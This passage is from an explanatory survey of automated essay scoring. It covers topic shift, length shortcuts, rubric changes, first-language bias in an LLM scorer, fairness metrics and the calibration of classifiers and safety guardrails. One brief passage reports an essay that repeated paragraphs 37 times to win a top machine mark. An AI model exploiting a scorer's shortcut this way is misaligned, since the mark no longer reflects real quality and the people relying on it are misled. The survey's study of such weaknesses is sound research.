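Validation on new Mars essays with the same pattern would find no errors. On four car-free city essays that deserve 2, 3, 4 and 5, the scorer's outputs span only 0.6 points instead of three. It still ranks the essays correctly, so its scores have a correlation of 1 with the correct marks. After rounding, however, the marks are 1, 1, 2 and 2, and QWK is 0.18. Anyone who marked a few of these essays could repair the scorer by multiplying each unrounded score's distance from 1 by five.

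The scorer does worse on the Venus essays. The weak essay digresses into comparing Venus with Mars, which adds five topic words and gives it a higher score than the strong one. Rescaling the scores can't fix this, because the scorer has ranked the essays in the wrong order.

### Length and other stand-ins for quality

Essay length alone can predict marks better than a small language model does. Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sub-3B Open Language Models Go in Zero-Shot Essay Scoring*, tested four small language models on ASAP against a baseline that used only essay length. The baseline reached a QWK of 0.52 and the best language model 0.39, while human raters agreed with each other at 0.77.

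A scorer can fail on a new topic because a feature that tracks quality in one set of answers may not track it in another. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) examined marks that six language-model judges gave to answers written by other language models. On any one question, longer answers tended to score higher, with a typical correlation between 0.60 and 0.74 for each judge, because an answer that covers more of the rubric is both longer and better. But one family of models wrote answers 2.3 times as long as the other's, and the two families' average scores were almost identical (0.875 and 0.868). Length was a sign of completeness within a question but not of which family wrote better answers. These judges applied a rubric, but a scorer that had learned to reward length from one family's answers would have misjudged the other's.

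Gao and colleagues say a scorer relies too much on such a feature, or takes a shortcut, when its marks correlate much more strongly with the feature than human marks do. They tested two scorers on recordings of people learning English. The first was a neural network that marks transcripts, and its marks had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the number of words spoken, compared with 0.66 for human marks. The second marked the audio directly and relied too heavily on speaking time, with a correlation of 0.71 compared with 0.45 for human marks.

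Someone who knows about a shortcut can exploit it. Gao and colleagues describe an earlier attempt to trick an automated essay scorer. The most successful essay repeated the same paragraphs 37 times and got the highest possible mark from the machine and the lowest from a human reader.

A new topic can break the link between length and quality even when no one is trying to cheat. ASAP's prompt 8 essays are, on average, almost seven times as long as its prompt 4 essays, so a scorer trained on prompt 8 may treat even a long answer to prompt 4 as too short. The predictive value of other features can also change between datasets. *Automated assessment of non-native learner essays* (2016) found that one set of linguistic features worked well on two datasets, but the most predictive features in the set differed between them.

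Gao and colleagues reduced the network's reliance on length by changing its training objective. Developers usually train such scorers to minimise the average squared difference between the scorer's marks and human marks. Gao and colleagues instead maximised the rank correlation between the two, minus a penalty proportional to the rank correlation between the network's marks and word count. With a penalty weight of about 0.13, the network relied on word count about as much as human raters did, and its accuracy remained competitive. Heavier penalties make cheating harder but reduce accuracy more. The method's main limitation is that developers can penalise only the features they already suspect.

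Language models that mark from instructions alone have had less chance to learn this shortcut. Qwen2.5-72B, which Gao and colleagues tested, agreed with human raters about as well as the trained network did, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.73 with word count. Nguyen and colleagues found the opposite bias in their small models, which became less generous relative to human raters as essays got longer in 11 of 12 set-ups. A school that replaces a trained scorer with an untrained one to stop favouring long essays might therefore end up penalising them.

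### Incompatible scales

On ASAP's prompt 1, marks run from 2 to 12, and on prompt 3 they run from 0 to 3. The usual way to convert a mark between scales is to keep its relative position in the range. An 8 on the first scale is 60 percent of the way up, which is 1.8 on the second and rounds to 2. This assumes that raters use the two scales in the same way. If the raters for prompt 3 reserve a 2 for very good work, the converted marks will be too high even when the scorer measures the essay's quality perfectly.

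Scorers also differ in how they use a scale. Nguyen and colleagues asked their models to mark several aspects of each essay from 0 to 10 and averaged the results. Qwen2.5-3B gave almost everything between 2 and 4, much as the toy scorer did with car-free cities, and its QWK was 0.20. They then stretched the averages so that the weakest essay on each prompt got the lowest possible mark and the strongest got the highest, which raised QWK to 0.39. Calculating the stretch from only 30 essays per prompt gave nearly the same result.

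This repair needs no human marks, but it assumes that each batch contains both very weak and very strong essays. In a weak class, the best essay would get full marks even if it didn't deserve them. Stretching also slightly lowered QWK for another model, SmolLM2, whose scores already covered most of the scale.

### A different genre or a source text

PERSUADE's rubric for essays about a source text requires evidence from that text, and a scorer trained on opinion essays has had no chance to learn how to judge the use of such evidence. This may be why such scorers lost much more accuracy on essays about a text than on other opinion essays.

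A scorer that reads only the essay also cannot check whether a student reported the source text accurately. Bexte and colleagues could not give their scorers the source texts, because the creators of PERSUADE had not published them. Their scorers could at most learn signs that usually accompany good use of a source, such as quotations.

*Task-Independent Features for Automated Essay Grading* found, on English and German essays, that scorers carried over better to new tasks when they used only task-independent features, and better still when the new task was of the same type. ASAP seems to show the same advantage for tasks of the same type. Scorers that Bexte and colleagues trained on a source-text prompt averaged 0.51 on the other source-text prompts and 0.42 on the rest. But ASAP's four source-text prompts also have similar scales, 0–3 or 0–4, while the other prompts' scales go as high as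 60, so the difference may be due to the scales rather than the type of task.

### A changed rubric

A changed rubric is a case of concept shift, as in the study by Kumar and colleagues, which uses essays from PERSUADE and six rubrics, two for each of three skills. One rubric covers the use of counterarguments, and another the reliance on facts over opinions. An essay that answers opposing arguments with only opinions could score well on the first and badly on the second.

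The team held out one skill at a time, trained Llama 3.1 8B on the four rubrics for the other two skills, and tested it on the held-out skill's two rubrics. They also set aside a fifth of the essays for testing. The model received an essay and the full rubric, then wrote a short justification followed by a label.

Their main measure was macro F1, which scores each of the five labels on missed and wrongly assigned cases, then averages the scores so that rare labels count as much as common ones. A perfect score is 1.

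| Model | Macro F1 on unseen rubrics |
|---|---|
| Llama, no training on the task | 0.22 |
| Llama, trained on other rubrics and other essays | 0.35 |
| The same, also trained to predict traits | 0.40 |
| Llama, trained on other rubrics, including human labels for the test essays | 0.43 |
| GPT-5 mini, no training on the task | 0.41 |
| GPT-5, no training on the task | 0.45 |

The traits are six properties that matter under many rubrics, such as how clearly an essay states its claim and how well it links evidence to that claim. GPT-4.1 rated every essay on each trait at one of three levels, and Llama learned to predict these ratings along with the label. For one essay that argued for keeping the electoral college, the model trained without traits gave the top label for drawing conclusions, two levels above the human label. The model trained with traits predicted that the essay only partially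 linked its evidence to its claim, and its label matched the human one.

Predicting traits helped when the test essays were new to the model (*p* = 0.006), but it did not raise macro F1 when the model had already trained on those essays with human labels. Asking the model to explain each trait rating removed the benefit. No human checked GPT-4.1's ratings, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on their accuracy.

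Human labels for the test essays raised macro F1 by about 0.08, even though the labels all came from the old rubrics. They may have helped the model learn the content of those essays, and may also have made the new scores easier to predict, because an essay that does well under four rubrics will often do well under a fifth. When Kumar and colleagues instead trained on the model's own old-rubric labels for these essays, the gain was only 0.02, which could easily be chance.

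The scorer depended on the rubric's description of what each level requires. When the team removed that description and left only the rubric's name and definition, agreement with human labels, corrected for chance, fell from 0.35 to 0.01. The study cannot show how much the change of rubric reduced accuracy, because it gives no results for new essays under the rubrics used in training.

### A limit on how bad the loss can be

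Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on a classifier's error on new data. It is easiest to follow for pass/fail marking, where a scorer's error is the share of essays it puts on the wrong side of the pass mark. For any scorer *h* in a given family of scorers,

target error of *h* ≤ source error of *h* + *D* + λ

**Source error** is how often *h* is wrong on essays like its training essays. Ordinary validation measures it.

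***D*** is a distance between the source and target essays. Any two scorers in the family disagree about some share of the source essays and some share of the target essays, and *D* is the largest gap between those two shares for any pair. Estimating it requires no human marks because it only compares scorers with each other.

**λ** is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single scorer in the family can achieve. If λ is high, no scorer in the family is good at both tasks.

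To prove the bound, let *h*\* be the scorer that achieves λ. On a target essay, *h* can be wrong only if *h*\* is wrong or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most *D* higher on target essays than on source essays, and they can disagree on a source essay only if one of them is wrong about it. So the target error of *h* is at most its source error, plus *D*, plus the source and target errors of *h*\*, which add up to λ.

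λ is the difficult term, because nobody can calculate it from unmarked essays. Suppose a school keeps the same essays but revises its rubric, and 30 percent of the pass/fail decisions change. *D* is zero, because the essays are identical. But any scorer must be wrong about each of those essays under either the old rubric or the new one, so λ is at least 0.3. A scorer that was perfect under the old rubric is now wrong 30 percent of the time, and an analysis of the essays alone would find no change at all.

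The limit can also be far too loose to predict the actual error. Suppose the toy scorer passes essays that it scores at 3.5 or higher. It makes no errors on Mars essays, and λ is zero because a scorer with the correct weights would be perfect on both topics. But one scorer in the family passes every essay with at least two topic words, and another fails every essay. They disagree about all the Mars essays and none of the car-free city essays, so *D* is 1. The theorem then guarantees only that the target error is at most 100 percent, which is true of any scorer. The toy scorer's actual error is 50 percent, because it fails every car-free city essay, including the half that should pass. The scorer with the correct weights has the same limit, though its error is zero. Vocabulary makes most essay topics easy to tell apart, so *D* will often be large for any family of scorers that can use individual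 words.

A related version in Tian (2024), *Lecture 2*, replaces λ with the average difference between the correct answers in the two settings. Estimating that average still requires marks from both. This version's distance term is usually even larger, because it includes every difference between the two sets of inputs, even those that would not affect any scorer in the family.

The theorem does help explain why making topics look alike can backfire. Methods that do this reduce *D*, but Zhang and colleagues object that they can also discard the information needed to judge whether an essay answers its question. If they do, even the best scorer using the information that remains will make more mistakes, and λ will rise.

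### What more varied training data can fix

Training on more topics is a good way to keep a scorer from relying on topic words. If the toy scorer is also trained on the car-free city essays, which contain no Mars words, only *a* = 1 fits those essays. *b* must then be 0 to fit the Mars essays. One extra topic is enough here because the false clue is entirely absent from it. It may not be enough for a real scorer, because real topics overlap more and a real scorer can use many more clues.

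Length is harder to deal with because it predicts marks on many topics, so adding essays on another topic may reinforce the scorer's reliance on it. A developer needs either a penalty like the one Gao and colleagues used or marked essays in which greater length doesn't mean higher quality, such as long, repetitive essays with low marks.

When essays are marked on different scales, someone has to work out how the marks correspond, because more data alone won't resolve the difference. To score a new genre, the scorer needs training essays from that genre, and if the essays are about a source text, it probably needs that text too.

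A changed rubric is the hardest case. If a scorer's only input is the essay, adding marks from a second rubric to its training data can give the same essay two correct scores, and the scorer can at best learn a compromise between them. Including the rubric in the input resolves this conflict. But each of Kumar and colleagues' models was trained on only four rubrics, and it is an open question whether training on hundreds would teach a model to apply a new one reliably.

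## Can a scorer cope with new topics and still misjudge some groups of writers?

Measuring a scorer's accuracy on each new topic shows how well it copes with those topics, but reveals little about whether it treats different writers alike. John Gayed of Waseda University in Japan studied both questions in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, published in July 2026. The scorer was about equally accurate on eight topics that were absent from its training data. But among essays that human raters had placed at the same level, it gave higher marks to speakers of some languages than to speakers of others.

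### Accuracy on eight new topics

Gayed started with Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight language model from Google, and trained a small set of added parameters on 480 marked essays from TOEFL, an English test for university applicants. The essays answered two prompts, one about the importance of cooperation and one about whether to study what interests you or what leads to a job. The model received the rubric, the topic and the essay, and learned to output only the human mark. It then scored all 12,100 essays in TOEFL11, a public collection, without further adjustment.

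*TOEFL11* (Blanchard, Tetreault and colleagues, 2013) describes a collection of essays written in the live TOEFL test in 2006 and 2007. ETS, which runs the test, built the collection. It has 1,100 essays from speakers of each of 11 languages, on eight prompts. At least two raters marked each essay from 1 to 5, and ETS usually averaged their marks, which gives a scale in half points. But the public version includes only a band for each essay: low (1 to 2), medium (2.5 to 3.5) or high (4 to 5).

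The scorer assigned the same band as the human raters to 77.8 percent of the essays. Its QWK was 0.702 overall and between 0.68 and 0.73 on every prompt. The two prompts closest in theme to the training topics had a QWK of 0.716, and the other six had 0.698. Only two scores were off by two bands, and the text of both essays breaks off mid-sentence, so the errors may come from the data.

Accuracy was stable across new topics, but these results do not rule out some loss from the change of topic. An earlier version of the scorer, trained on 120 essays, had reached 0.828 on other essays about the same two topics, measured with half-point marks. On the band scale, an essay that deserves a 2 and gets a 2.5 counts as a whole band wrong, so some of the drop from 0.828 to 0.702 probably comes from the coarser scale.

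Liu, Lu and Qi's *Comparing GPT-based approaches in automated writing evaluation* (2025), which reported 0.81 on familiar prompts, used the same three bands. Its models scored 0.11 higher, which may be because the prompts were familiar, but they had also trained on 3,192 essays instead of 480. The comparison therefore can't show the size of any loss on new topics.

### Why overall accuracy hides the difference

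The scorer chose the right band for 76.5 percent of German speakers' essays and 79.1 percent of Japanese speakers' essays. The results are very different when the essays are split by the band that human raters gave them.

| Human band | German speakers' essays | Scorer agreed | Japanese speakers' essays | Scorer agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 15 | 20.0% | 233 | 63.9% |
| Medium | 412 | 63.6% | 679 | 91.9% |
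| High | 673 | 85.6% | 188 | 51.6% |
| **All** | **1,100** | **76.5%** | **1,100** | **79.1%** |

The scorer put nearly half of the best essays by Japanese speakers in the medium band, but only about one in seven of the best essays by German speakers. It also put 12 of the 15 weakest essays by German speakers in a higher band, although 15 essays are too few for a reliable percentage.

The overall figures are close because most of each group's essays fall in the band where the scorer is most accurate for that group. Most German speakers' essays are in the high band, where a generous mark doesn't reduce agreement. If Japanese speakers' essays had the same mix of bands as German speakers', and the scorer's accuracy on them in each band stayed the same, it would agree with human raters on only 67 percent of them.

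Overall figures can also suggest bias where there is none. Across all languages, the scorer agreed with human raters on 57.6 percent of low essays, 84.9 percent of medium ones and 73.0 percent of high ones. A scorer with those same rates for every group would agree with human raters on 75.4 percent of Arabic speakers' essays and 79.5 percent of Chinese speakers'. The gap would arise only because 27 percent of the Arabic speakers' essays are in the low band, against 9 percent of the Chinese speakers'. A fair comparison therefore needs essays of the same true quality, and researchers usually have to use the human mark as a proxy for true quality.

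### The offset within each band

Comparing bands still misses some differences, because the scorer can mark an essay half a point too high without moving it to another band. Gayed therefore used the scorer's half-point marks:

1. Take all the essays that human raters put in one band, whatever the writers' first languages.
2. Calculate the average and standard deviation of the scorer's marks for those essays.
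3. Express each mark as a distance from that average, in standard deviations. If the scorer's marks in the medium band averaged 3.1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, an essay that it marked 3.5 would be at +0.8.
4. Do the same for the other bands, then average the distances over each language's 1,100 essays.

If the groups wrote equally well within each band, an unbiased scorer would give every group an average near zero. The actual averages differed widely.

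| First language | Average offset, in standard deviations | Share of essays in the high band | Essays in the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | +0.55 | 61% | 26 |
| French | +0.32 | 42% | 23 |
| Hindi | +0.29 | 58% | 13 |
| Spanish | +0.11 | 42% | 52 |
| Turkish | −0.01 | 36% | 9 |
| Italian | −0.01 | 28% | 5 |
| Telugu | −0.10 | 32% | 7 |
| Chinese | −0.23 | 25% | 83 |
| Arabic | −0.24 | 18% | 30 |
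| Japanese | −0.34 | 17% | 50 |
| Korean | −0.34 | 23% | 56 |

On the original scale, speakers of the four European languages scored higher than speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean in every band, by 0.21 points for low essays, 0.33 for medium ones and 0.30 for high ones. A gap of 0.33 is equivalent to an extra half point on two of every three European essays. The languages ranked in nearly the same order in every band, with rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.96, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. The regional grouping is only approximate, since Hindi speakers did nearly as well as French speakers and Italian speakers got no advantage.

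The gap matters most near a threshold. Among essays that human raters put in the low band, the scorer gave a higher band to 52 percent of those by speakers of European languages and 34 percent of those by speakers of East Asian languages. If the medium band were the pass mark, weak writers from the first group would pass more often than those from the second.

### Bias or better essays?

Gayed gives two possible explanations and concludes that the public data cannot fully separate them. One is that essay quality differs between language groups within each band. The high band includes everything from 4 to 5, so if German speakers' essays are mostly near 5 and Japanese speakers' mostly near 4, their scores should differ. The table gives some support for this, since the languages rank in almost the same order by offset as by share of essays in the high band, with a rank correlation of about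 0.96. Groups with more essays in the high band would also tend to have better essays within each band.

Errors in human marks can create a gap too. When an essay from a strong group and one from a weak group get the same human mark, the raters are more likely to have marked the first too low. For this reason, ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021) suggests it may be better to compare essays with equal true scores. An essay's true score is the average mark it would get from all possible trained raters.

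We can roughly estimate the size of this effect by assuming that 80 percent of the variation in human marks within each group reflects real differences in quality. The best estimate of an essay's true score is then its human mark moved one fifth of the way towards its group's average. If we give each TOEFL11 essay the middle mark of its band, European-language speakers average 3.54 and East Asian-language speakers 3.10. When the human marks were identical, a perfect scorer would therefore mark the European-language speakers' essays about 0.09 points higher (a fifth of 0.44). That is well short of the gaps of 0.21 to 0.33, but the width of the bands could account for some or all of the rest.

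The other explanation is bias. The scorer may give more weight than the rubric does to ways of organising an argument, sentence structures or errors that are common among speakers of a particular language. The close match between the offset and each group's share of essays rated high also fits this explanation. If essays with features typical of Japanese speakers' English usually get lower marks, a scorer can learn to treat those features as signs of low quality. It would then mark down a strong essay that contained them, much as the toy scorer marked down essays without Mars words.

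Essay length could explain part of the difference between groups. Figures from Blanchard and colleagues imply that German speakers wrote about 377 words on average and Japanese speakers about 311. But length cannot explain all of it, because Chinese speakers wrote about 362 words and Italian speakers about 324, yet the Chinese speakers had the lower offset. Anyone with the scorer's marks could test the effect of length further by comparing essays of similar length within each band.

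An imbalance in the training set is a less likely cause. If the scorer favoured groups with more training essays, the offset should rise with the number of essays, but Gayed found a correlation of −0.43, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.18). Korean and Spanish speakers had written almost the same number of training essays but had offsets of opposite sign, and Chinese speakers, who had written the most, had a negative offset. This test covers only 11 languages and does not account for the marks on the training essays. If most of the 56 essays by Korean speakers had low marks, the scorer could still have learned a bias from them.

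The half-point human marks would largely settle the question, because researchers could compare essays with exactly the same mark instead of the same band. Without those marks, new raters could mark a sample of the essays without knowing the writers' first languages. Several new marks per essay would be better than one, since averaging them reduces the effect of rater error. If the gap disappeared among essays with equal averages, the scorer would have been detecting real differences in quality. If it remained, the scorer would be biased relative to human raters. Neither method would reveal a bias that the raters shared.

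Correcting the scorer before anyone has done this would be risky. Subtracting each group's offset would penalise German speakers if their essays really were better. It would also give two identical essays different marks because their writers have different first languages, which a testing organisation would find hard to defend.

### The standardised mean difference

Testing organisations commonly check for group bias with the standardised mean difference. For each group of writers, they subtract the average human mark from the scorer's average mark, then divide by a standard deviation so that results can be compared between scales. The Texas Education Agency uses a pooled standard deviation, which combines the spread of the human and machine marks, while ETS also describes using the standard deviation of the human marks alone. If human raters give a group an average of 3.00, the scorer gives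 it 3.12, and the standard deviation is 0.8, the standardised mean difference is +0.15.

The Texas check on average marks, with its limit of 0.15, uses this measure. ETS says that 0.10 and 0.15 are common limits for subgroups, but it uses them to decide what to investigate, not to pass or fail a scorer automatically. It describes a test with five written questions. On two of them, the scorer differed noticeably from human raters for a racial or ethnic group. The developers accepted a difference of 0.12 on one question because the group was small and a review found no real fairness problem. They dropped the other question, with a difference of 0.145, because its wording was potentially troublesome, the group was large, and the difference substantially affected many of its members' scores. The scorer was also inaccurate on that question overall, with a QWK of 0.50, compared with 0.85 between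 human raters.

Liu, Qi and Lu used the standardised mean difference to check scoring by first language in another 2025 paper, *Enhancing GPT-based automated essay scoring*. According to Gayed, they trained GPT-3.5 on 2,640 TOEFL11 essays by speakers of Chinese, French, German and Spanish, then tested it on another 220 from each group. The model gave all four groups higher scores than human raters did. The gap was largest for German speakers, at +0.29, about twice the looser of the common limits. The model met ETS's reliability thresholds only for Spanish speakers.

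This study's training and test essays covered the same prompts and language groups, so the results do not show how the model would treat writers unlike those in its training data. The study also did not split its group comparisons by level, and its test set included only four low-band essays by German speakers, all of which the model moved up to medium. Still, two models from different companies both favoured German speakers, which suggests that the cause is in the writing rather than in one particular model. The sizes of the two effects are not comparable, because the +0.29 measures how far the model's marks were above human marks, while the +0.55 measures how far the other scorer's marks for German speakers were above its average for essays in the same band.

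A scorer can also pass a check on a group's average marks while misjudging many of its members, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. In Gayed's results, the scorer rated 84 of the Japanese speakers' low essays too high and 91 of their high essays too low, and got 55 medium essays wrong. If we number the bands 1 to 3 and use the standard deviation of the human bands across the whole collection, the standardised mean difference for Japanese speakers must be between −0.09 and +0.07, whichever way those 55 errors went. The scorer would pass even the stricter limit of 0.10, despite putting nearly half of this group's high essays in too low a band. For German speakers, the figure could be no higher than +0.09. A testing organisation needs to check the difference at each score level as well as for the whole group.

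### Are more general scorers less fair?

Yang, Raković and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Tapestry of Automated Essay Scoring*, tested nine older scoring methods on 20,626 PERSUADE essays, which come with information about the students' backgrounds. Five methods were trained on essays from the prompt they would score, and four only on essays from other prompts. The best same-prompt scorer, a shortened version of the language model BERT, had an average QWK of 0.81. The best scorer for new prompts reached 0.74 and was a simpler statistical model that used hand-designed features such as grammatical errors and readability. It scored well above the more complex neural networks built for new prompts.

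One of Yang and colleagues' measures of fairness compares students at the same level. It first predicts the scorer's error on each essay from the human mark alone, then adds information about the student's background. If the second prediction is better, the scorer's errors depend on background even among students with the same human mark. Of the five characteristics in the study, economic status was most often associated with bias, and gender showed relatively little.

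For economic status, the same-prompt scorers showed significant bias by this measure on an average of 2.4 of the 12 prompts, compared with 1.25 for the scorers trained on other prompts. The effects were small. Where bias was significant, economic status explained 0.5 to 2.8 percent of the variation in a scorer's errors. Another measure, which ignores the human mark, gave averages of 2.4 and 2.25, but one older neural network accounted for 10 of the 12 cases among the same-prompt scorers. Without that network, their average falls to 0.5, and the scorers trained on other prompts look more biased. The study therefore doesn't show that same-prompt scorers are generally less fair.

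A scorer can at least handle new topics well without becoming less fair by these measures. The simple statistical model was the most accurate of the four on new prompts. After taking the human mark into account, Yang and colleagues found that this model showed no significant bias by economic status on any of the 12 prompts, while a neural network that reached 0.68 on new prompts showed bias on three. This measure relies on human marks, so rater error can distort it, as it can the comparison of first languages.

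English learners may face similar problems in ordinary school assessments. *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring* (Huang and Wilson, 2025) found that a traditional scorer and language models given instructions both scored English learners' essays differently from human raters, although the traditional scorer had larger gaps overall. Moderation classifiers and detectors of AI-written text can make similar errors with dialects and non-native English.

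Adding training data from a group of writers may not be enough to stop a scorer from misjudging them. *Mitigating Bias in Automated Grading Systems for ESL Learners* (2026) cites evidence that scorers penalise second-language students relative to native speakers with the same human marks, even when overall accuracy is high. It argues that giving second-language essays more weight in training often fails because it does not teach the model why such an essay is as good as a native speaker's. Other methods, such as training the model to ignore signs of a writer's background, often reduce bias but also lower overall accuracy.

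## Why does a failing scorer give no warning?

People found every problem described so far by comparing a scorer's marks with human ones. Without that comparison, a school sees only the scorer's output. Even if that output includes a confidence level, it may give no warning, because a scorer can become more confident as it gets less accurate.

### Ranking, calibration and decisions

A scorer that passes essays above a fixed threshold ranks them well if those that deserve to pass score higher than those that don't. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the probability that a random essay that deserves to pass scores higher than a random one that doesn't. AUROC is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. Calibration, the match between a scorer's confidence and its accuracy, is a separate property from ranking. The scorer's decisions depend on where the scores fall relative to the threshold,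 which neither property measures. For a guardrail, the most relevant measure is often the false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests that it flags.

A scorer's ranking, pass/fail decisions and calibration can each fail while the others hold. Suppose 70 percent of essays deserve to pass, and a scorer gives every essay a 70 percent chance of passing. It is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5. If another scorer ranks essays perfectly, subtracting two points from every score leaves its AUROC at 1, but many students who should pass now fail. A third scorer reports 60 percent confidence in each decision and is right 60 percent of the time. If a software change makes it report 99 percent instead, its ranking and decisions stay the same, but it is now badly calibrated.

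To measure any of the three on new essays, a school needs the correct marks for those essays. Without them, it can still track the scorer's average confidence and the share of students who pass, but neither is a reliable sign of trouble.

### Scores without a confidence

Most essay scorers output a single score without indicating how reliable it is. In *Beyond the Score*, Karim, Wang and Yuan (2025) see this as a main obstacle to using them in high-stakes exams. The Mars scorer, for example, returns only the average of its 25 estimates. It could also report how much the estimates vary, but they all come from the same network. If that network relies on topic words, the estimates may be very similar and all be wrong.

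Karim and colleagues used a method called conformal prediction, which returns a set of plausible marks instead of one:

1. Train a language model to give a probability to every possible mark.
2. Run it on marked essays that it did not train on. For each one, subtract the probability it gave to the correct mark from 1.
3. Find the cut-off that 90 percent of these values do not exceed.
4. For a new essay, return every mark whose own value is at or below the cut-off.

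If the cut-off is 0.85, the set includes every mark with a probability of at least 15 percent. An essay with a 50 percent chance of an 8, 30 percent of a 9 and 12 percent of a 7 would get the set {8, 9}. On ASAP's first prompt, which has eleven possible marks, Llama 3 8B's best guess was right 54 percent of the time. Its sets contained the human mark 91 percent of the time and averaged 2.8 marks.

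The 90 percent guarantee holds only if the new essays come from the same distribution as those in step 2, and Karim and colleagues warn that a drift in topic could weaken it. The sets depend on the model's own probabilities. If the model gives a wrong mark 95 percent probability for an essay on a new topic, the set will contain only that mark, which a teacher would read as a sign of certainty.

### Why confidence stays high on unfamiliar inputs

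A pass/fail classifier commonly calculates a number *s* and converts it into a probability of passing with the logistic function,

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

The further *s* is from zero, the closer *p* is to 0 or 1. But *s* measures how strongly the input's features point towards one class, not how much the input resembles the training data.

The toy scorer from earlier gives topic words twice the weight of transitional phrases. Let the pass mark be 3.5 and let *s* be twice the amount by which an essay's score exceeds the pass mark. The strongest car-free cities essay deserves a 5 but scores 1.8, so *s* is −3.4. The scorer therefore gives the essay a 3 percent chance of passing, which means it makes the wrong decision with 97 percent confidence.

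| Essays | Range of scores | Average confidence | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars | 2.0 to 5.0 | 84% | 4 of 4 |
| Car-free cities | 1.2 to 1.8 | 98% | 2 of 4 |

The scorer's confidence rises on the new topic because essays without Mars words score further from the pass mark than any Mars essay did. Any positive factor in place of two would give the same result. Texas sends low-confidence responses to human raters. A rule like that would flag the middling Mars essays, which this scorer marks correctly, before any of the essays on car-free cities. Texas's separate check for unfamiliar vocabulary would be more likely to catch the car-free cities essays.

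With more than two classes, a network usually calculates one number per class and converts them into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each number and divides by the total. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the resulting confidence can get as close to 100 percent as you like. Their theorem covers networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and leave a positive one unchanged. The argument goes as follows:

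1. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within a region, each class's number is a linear function of the input.
2. Take almost any input and multiply it by larger and larger amounts. Eventually it enters a region that it never leaves.
3. In that region the numbers for different classes grow at different rates, so the gap between the highest and the rest grows without limit.
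4. Softmax depends only on these gaps. With two classes, a gap of 2 gives a confidence of 88 percent, and a gap of 10 gives 99.995 percent.

A common way to make a network less confident is to divide all the numbers by a constant. This doesn't prevent the problem, because a gap that grows without limit still grows without limit after the division.

The theorem requires inputs that can grow indefinitely. Hein and colleagues point out that images don't meet this condition because pixel values have a maximum, and essays can't be scaled up indefinitely either. Language models also contain parts that the theorem doesn't cover. It therefore can't prove that an essay scorer will be overconfident on a new topic, but it undermines the assumption that a network's confidence naturally falls as inputs become stranger. Confidence does fall this way in some designs, such as radial basis function networks,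 where each training example influences the output less as the input gets farther from it. Far from all the training examples, the network gives every class about the same probability.

### Measuring calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, used what is now the usual summary of calibration, expected calibration error (ECE). It groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

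ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of predictions in group *m*, and *n* is the total. Suppose a scorer makes 100 pass/fail decisions:

| Stated confidence | Decisions | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100% | 60 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 70–80% | 30 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 50–60% | 10 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.14. This average can hide the most harmful errors, such as the 15 wrong decisions that the scorer made with about 95 percent confidence. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) therefore reports a second figure for guardrails, the share of all examples that a model gets wrong with over 90 percent confidence. Qwen3Guard, one of the most accurate guardrails in that comparison, did much worse on both measures than LLaDA-Guard, the best-calibrated one, which had an average ECE of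 0.0875.

Guo and colleagues found that the larger image classifiers of the time were more accurate than older ones but also more overconfident. They suggest that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still improve on its training objective by becoming more confident. *VOLTA* (2026) notes that some later designs combined high accuracy with good calibration. Guo and colleagues' remedy, temperature scaling, divides the softmax's inputs by a constant chosen on validation data. This often works well, but they assumed that the training, validation and test data all came from the same distribution, so the constant may be wrong for data from a different one.

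Guardrails have been hard to calibrate even on public benchmarks. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that the best model had an average ECE of 0.144 when classifying user prompts, and that several models assigned more than 90 percent confidence to most of their predictions. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trained separate models to judge whether a guardrail is right and tested them on 13 unseen datasets. The best-calibrated pairing of judge and guardrail still had an ECE of 0.206.

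### A confident classifier at chance level

Safety classifiers often take as input a language model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a text. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to a classifier when the embeddings change, as they would if a developer updated the language model but not the classifier. They took 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic, and trained a logistic classifier on embeddings from small Qwen models. They then added random noise to the test embeddings to simulate an update.

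The classifier started with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90. Noise of 0.028 per coordinate reduced its AUROC to 0.50, which is chance level, and its accuracy to 52 percent, but its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. A team that tracked average confidence would have seen some decline, but nothing to suggest that the classifier was now guessing. At the highest noise level, ECE rose from 0.012 to 0.226, and predictions made with 90 percent confidence were right 56 percent of the time. Sahoo and colleagues report that the classifier made 72 percent of its errors with confidence above 80 percent, although their other figures imply that this share of errors was about 80 percent.

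The explanation for the high confidence is convincing. Noise adds a random amount to each comment's *s*. If it adds −4 to an *s* of 2, the new value is −2, and the classifier is as confident as before, but in the opposite answer.

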